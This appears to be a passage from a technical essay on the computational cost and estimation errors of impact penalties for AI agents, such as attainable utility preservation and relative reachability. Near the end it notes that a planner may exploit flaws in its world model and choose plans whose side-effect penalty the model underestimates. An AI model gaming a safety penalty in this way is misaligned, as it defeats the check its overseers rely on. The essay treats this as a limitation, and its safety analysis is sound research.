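Suppose that after each step the robot may or may not see its owner in the kitchen. With two possible observations at each of ten steps, every plan has 1,024 possible sequences of observations. The software must then evaluate 10 billion histories and make 300 billion look-ups. This total also covers agents that adapt to what they see, because it includes every action after every observation.

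The software can still share branches between comparisons, because the average value after an action is the average of the values it finds for each observation that may follow. But a camera can produce far more than two images, too many for any planner to list. In practice the software would sample, for example by simulating each partial plan 100 times and averaging the results. For the 1,000 candidate plans, this takes at most 33 million look-ups, however many observations are possible, but sampling adds some random error to every average.

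### Working backwards from the end of the wait

For a small world with known rules, there is a much cheaper method. An agent that is waiting always does the same thing, so the software can work out the result of waiting once for each state instead of once for each plan. Let Wᵢ(s, k) be the expected attainable utility for goal i after the agent starts in state s and does nothing for k steps. Then:

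Wᵢ(s, 0) = Vᵢ(s)

Wᵢ(s, k) = Σ over s′ of p(s′ | s, ∅) · Wᵢ(s′, k − 1)

Vᵢ(s) is the attainable utility in state s, and p(s′ | s, ∅) is the probability that a no-op leads from s to s′. In the second line, waiting k steps is the same as waiting one step and then k − 1 more.

For the vase on the washing machine, the calculation starts from the state in which the vase is broken and attainable utility for the flower goal is 0. One minute before the fall, the value after one no-op is therefore 0. Two minutes before, the value after two no-ops is 0, and so on back to the moment when the robot puts the vase down.

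When r steps of the plan remain, the long-term penalty for action a is:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ over i of wᵢ · | Wᵢ(s, r) − Σ over s′ of p(s′ | s, a) · Wᵢ(s′, r − 1) |

The wᵢ are the weights of the auxiliary goals. The first term inside the bars is for r no-ops, and the second is for the action followed by r − 1 no-ops. Every action uses the same table of W, so the software never has to simulate a wait again.

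With S states, G goals and H waiting steps, the table has S × G × H entries. Each entry takes one look-up if a no-op has only one possible result, or b look-ups if it can lead to b different states. A grid with 60 states, 30 goals and ten steps needs 18,000 entries. Finding the penalty for each of the four actions other than the no-op, in every state and for every number of steps left, takes another 72,000 comparisons. The total is 90,000, less than 1/3,000 of 293 million. The software must also compute Vᵢ once for each goal.

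Long waits can also take little computation. If the environment is deterministic, a table of where each state leads after one no-op can be used to build the table for two no-ops, then four, and so on. About 25 doublings reach half of a 100-year epoch, and combining the tables covers any number of steps up to the full epoch.

Since the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each action, the planner can find the best plan by the same backward method without listing every plan. Turner's rule about past penalties complicates this, because it makes the score depend on the penalties the agent has already incurred. The planner would have to include their running total in the state.

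Krakovna and colleagues work backwards in a similar way to compute rollout values, the discounted averages over the whole wait. Their method needs one number per state and goal, rather than one for each length of wait. Their definition is a safer starting point for an implementation than the recursion printed in their paper, which multiplies the second term by an extra 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, this extra factor would shrink the weight of the next step to a hundredth of its proper size and the weight of later steps even further, so a delayed fall would hardly count.

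The backward method is impractical when the world has many states. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so 40 such facts give about 1.1 trillion. The method also needs goals that depend only on the present state. The goals Turner used in 2018 depend on whole sequences of actions and observations, so in general the software would have to treat every history as a separate state, and the table would be as large as the tree of plans.

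### Learned values and pairs of states

In a large world, a neural network can estimate attainable utility, so the agent doesn't need a stored value for each state. Turner and colleagues contrasted this method with relative reachability, which in its exact form considers every pair of states. With 60 states, that means 3,600 pairs, while attainable utility for 30 auxiliary goals takes 1,800 values, one per state for each goal. With a billion states, it means 10^18 pairs, compared with a billion values per goal. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact form is not tractable beyond gridworlds. Each time their agent moves from s to s′, it may have to update every pair whose first state can lead to s and whose second state can be reached from s′.

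AUP takes less computation than relative reachability mostly because it uses fewer goals. Relative reachability in effect uses one goal for every state. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead, and with 30 of these, relative reachability should take about as much computation as AUP with 30 auxiliary goals.

In the SafeLife experiments, a run of AUP with learned auxiliary values took Turner and colleagues 8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6 hours for PPO without a penalty. But they used only one auxiliary goal, and its network needed a million steps of training. At that rate, 30 goals would take 30 million steps, six times as many as the entire run. They suggested training the auxiliary networks and the agent on the same experience, which is how their gridworld agent learned its tables. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lists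 the need to compute optimal Q-values for the auxiliary goals as one of AUP's main limitations.

The overhead matters because competition gives developers a reason to drop safety measures that slow them down. Turner later listed reasons a critic might reasonably doubt that impact measures would help much, including computing time and the extra training needed if designers start with a strict penalty and relax it gradually.

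These figures do not include any waiting. To add a ten-step wait to the SafeLife training, the software would simulate nine no-ops after each real action and ten in the branch without the action. Extending the previous action's branch by one step, instead of simulating the branch without the action from scratch, would reduce the total from 19 simulated steps per action to ten. Over the 3.9 million steps of training with the penalty, the software would simulate 39 million steps, or several times more if chance events require repeated sampling. This is probably practical for a designer who can copy the game's state, but nobody has an exact simulator of a real setting such as a kitchen.

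Krakovna and colleagues left computing the baseline without a model to future work. One possible approach uses the backward recursion. Whenever the agent does nothing in state s and ends up in s′, it can move its estimate of Wᵢ(s, k) towards Wᵢ(s′, k − 1). This requires no simulator, but the agent has to do nothing in dangerous situations to find out what follows. For example, the robot might have to watch several vases fall before it learned to leave them on the table.

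### Errors that grow during the wait

The alternative is a learned world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next. To simulate a wait, the software usually feeds each prediction back into the network to get the next one, so an early mistake affects everything after it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rough formula for how large the error can become:

error after H steps ≈ ε · L^H / (L − 1)

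Here ε is the largest error in a single step, and L describes how strongly nearby states diverge under the model's rules. Suppose the model misplaces the vase by up to a millimetre at each step and L is 1.1. After ten steps the error could be 26 millimetres, and after 100 steps it could be 138 metres, which would make the prediction useless.

If L is below 1, nearby states converge and the error stays bounded. This may often be true of simulated waiting, because a room tends to settle when the robot stands still. *SmallWorlds* (2025) tested several world models on increasingly long predictions. One model was accurate at first, but its error then grew exponentially. In a task where an object spins, however, the error fell over time, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict. A vase creeping towards the edge of a running machine is harder to predict, because a millimetre's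 difference in position can determine whether it falls.

Newer training methods reduce the drift. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) replays 100-step sequences of robot actions through three world models. The models' predictions are similar in quality early on, but by step 100 those of one baseline model are badly corrupted in all three examples. Predictions from a model trained with the paper's own method degrade less. These are example images, so they do not show how often each model fails. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews the available remedies and concludes that "none eliminates the problem".

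The survey *World Models* (2026) describes common methods that stop errors from building up by keeping simulated runs short and starting them from real states. These methods are of little use for measuring long-term effects, because a two-minute run can't include a fall that happens after ten minutes.

Another approach is to use many models. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses 100 models where an earlier method used five. It also adds an operation inside each network that keeps its signals within a fixed range, so the average predicted state can move away from the starting state at most in proportion to the number of steps. This rules out the most extreme predictions, but the remaining ones can still be wrong. Running 100 models also takes 100 times as much simulation work as running one, although they can run in parallel.

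A model that predicts the end of the wait directly looks more promising. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) compares matched models of worlds described in text and finds that those that did not take their own predicted states as input were more accurate over long periods. The step-by-step models kept carrying forward a false fact planted in the state, whereas its effect faded in a model that reasoned about the intermediate steps without re-entering them as new states. Direct prediction should suit partial-plan comparison especially well, because the action during the wait never changes. A network would only have to learn what a state becomes after a given number of no-ops, and one prediction could replace the whole simulated wait. Nobody seems to have tried this for an impact penalty.

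A planner can also exploit flaws in its model, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that this may get worse the more it plans with that model. An agent that picks the best of ten million plans may well pick one whose penalty the model underestimates. Turner thought in 2018 that an agent with a terrible model was unlikely to have a large impact unless someone placed it near the means to do so. That is plausible if the model is wrong about everything, but less so if it models the task very well and is wrong only about delayed damage.

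### Subtracting two nearly equal values

The penalty is the difference between two estimates, and it can be much smaller than the error in either. In Turner and colleagues' convergence proof, the error in each goal's penalty can be as large as the errors in its two Q-values combined. In their off-switch example, the one-step values are 250 and 249. If each estimate may be off by 1%, a penalty that should be 1 could be computed as anything from 0 to about 6. If the software instead compares the values after waiting in both branches, they are 250 and 0, and a 1% error hardly matters. Waiting can therefore make the difference easier to detect, although it makes the prediction harder.

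Errors that affect both branches equally cancel, so a model that overestimates every future by the same amount still gives the right penalty. Turner and colleagues suggested, as future work, that the agent could directly learn the difference between acting and doing nothing, instead of subtracting one large estimate from another.

Sampling error can also penalize harmless actions. Suppose the auxiliary goal is to greet a visitor, who comes half the time whatever the robot does. Attainable utility is 1 if the visitor comes and 0 otherwise. Lifting a box makes no difference, so its penalty should be 0. But if the software simulates each branch 100 times, and the visitor comes 53 times in one branch and 46 times in the other, the penalty is 0.07. Because the penalty takes the absolute value of the difference, chance gains and losses do not cancel across actions. The false penalty averages about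 0.056 per action, so ten harmless actions would add about 0.56 to the robot's total penalty. To reduce the typical error to 0.005, the software would need 20,000 simulations of each branch.

A simulator can avoid most of this by using the same chance events in both branches. The visitor then comes in both or in neither, so lifting the box gets a penalty of exactly 0. If another action drives the visitor away in 1% of cases, about 400 pairs of simulations give the same precision as 20,000 independent ones.

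Ordinary learned models do not necessarily give both sides of a comparison the same chance events. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) study counterfactual world models, which address this. These models take a record of what happened and predict how it would have differed under another action with the same chance events. Their example is a planet whose three suns move chaotically. Someone who took shelter a day too late could hardly have predicted how the suns would move, but could use their actual movements to work out whether sheltering earlier would have helped.

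Kim and colleagues prove that such a model can be easier to learn than an ordinary one when the world's randomness is complex compared with the effects of actions. Under those conditions, a set of paired examples guarantees a smaller error than any ordinary model can guarantee from twice as many single outcomes. Each pair shows the results of two actions under identical chance events, and such pairs are rarely available outside a simulator. Their other method starts with an ordinary model that turns random noise into predictions. It infers the noise that would have produced the observed result, then reruns the model with that noise and a different action. In theory the answer can be exact even if the model is wrong about how likely each kind of noise is, as long as the rest of the model is right and the method can recover the noise.

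Kim and colleagues use these models to train agents, not to measure side effects. The method needs a record of what happened, so it can't provide an action's penalty before the robot acts, but it could provide the penalty during training. After the robot had spent a morning in the kitchen, the software would edit the recording twice for each action, stopping the robot just before the action in one version and just after it in the other. The same visitors would arrive in both versions unless the action kept them away.

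Matching the chance events helps only while the two branches stay similar. In the chaotic worlds that Lindner and colleagues describe, one movement can change everything that follows, and the same random events may then produce quite different outcomes. If so, the software would again have to average over many simulations to tell small penalties apart from noise.
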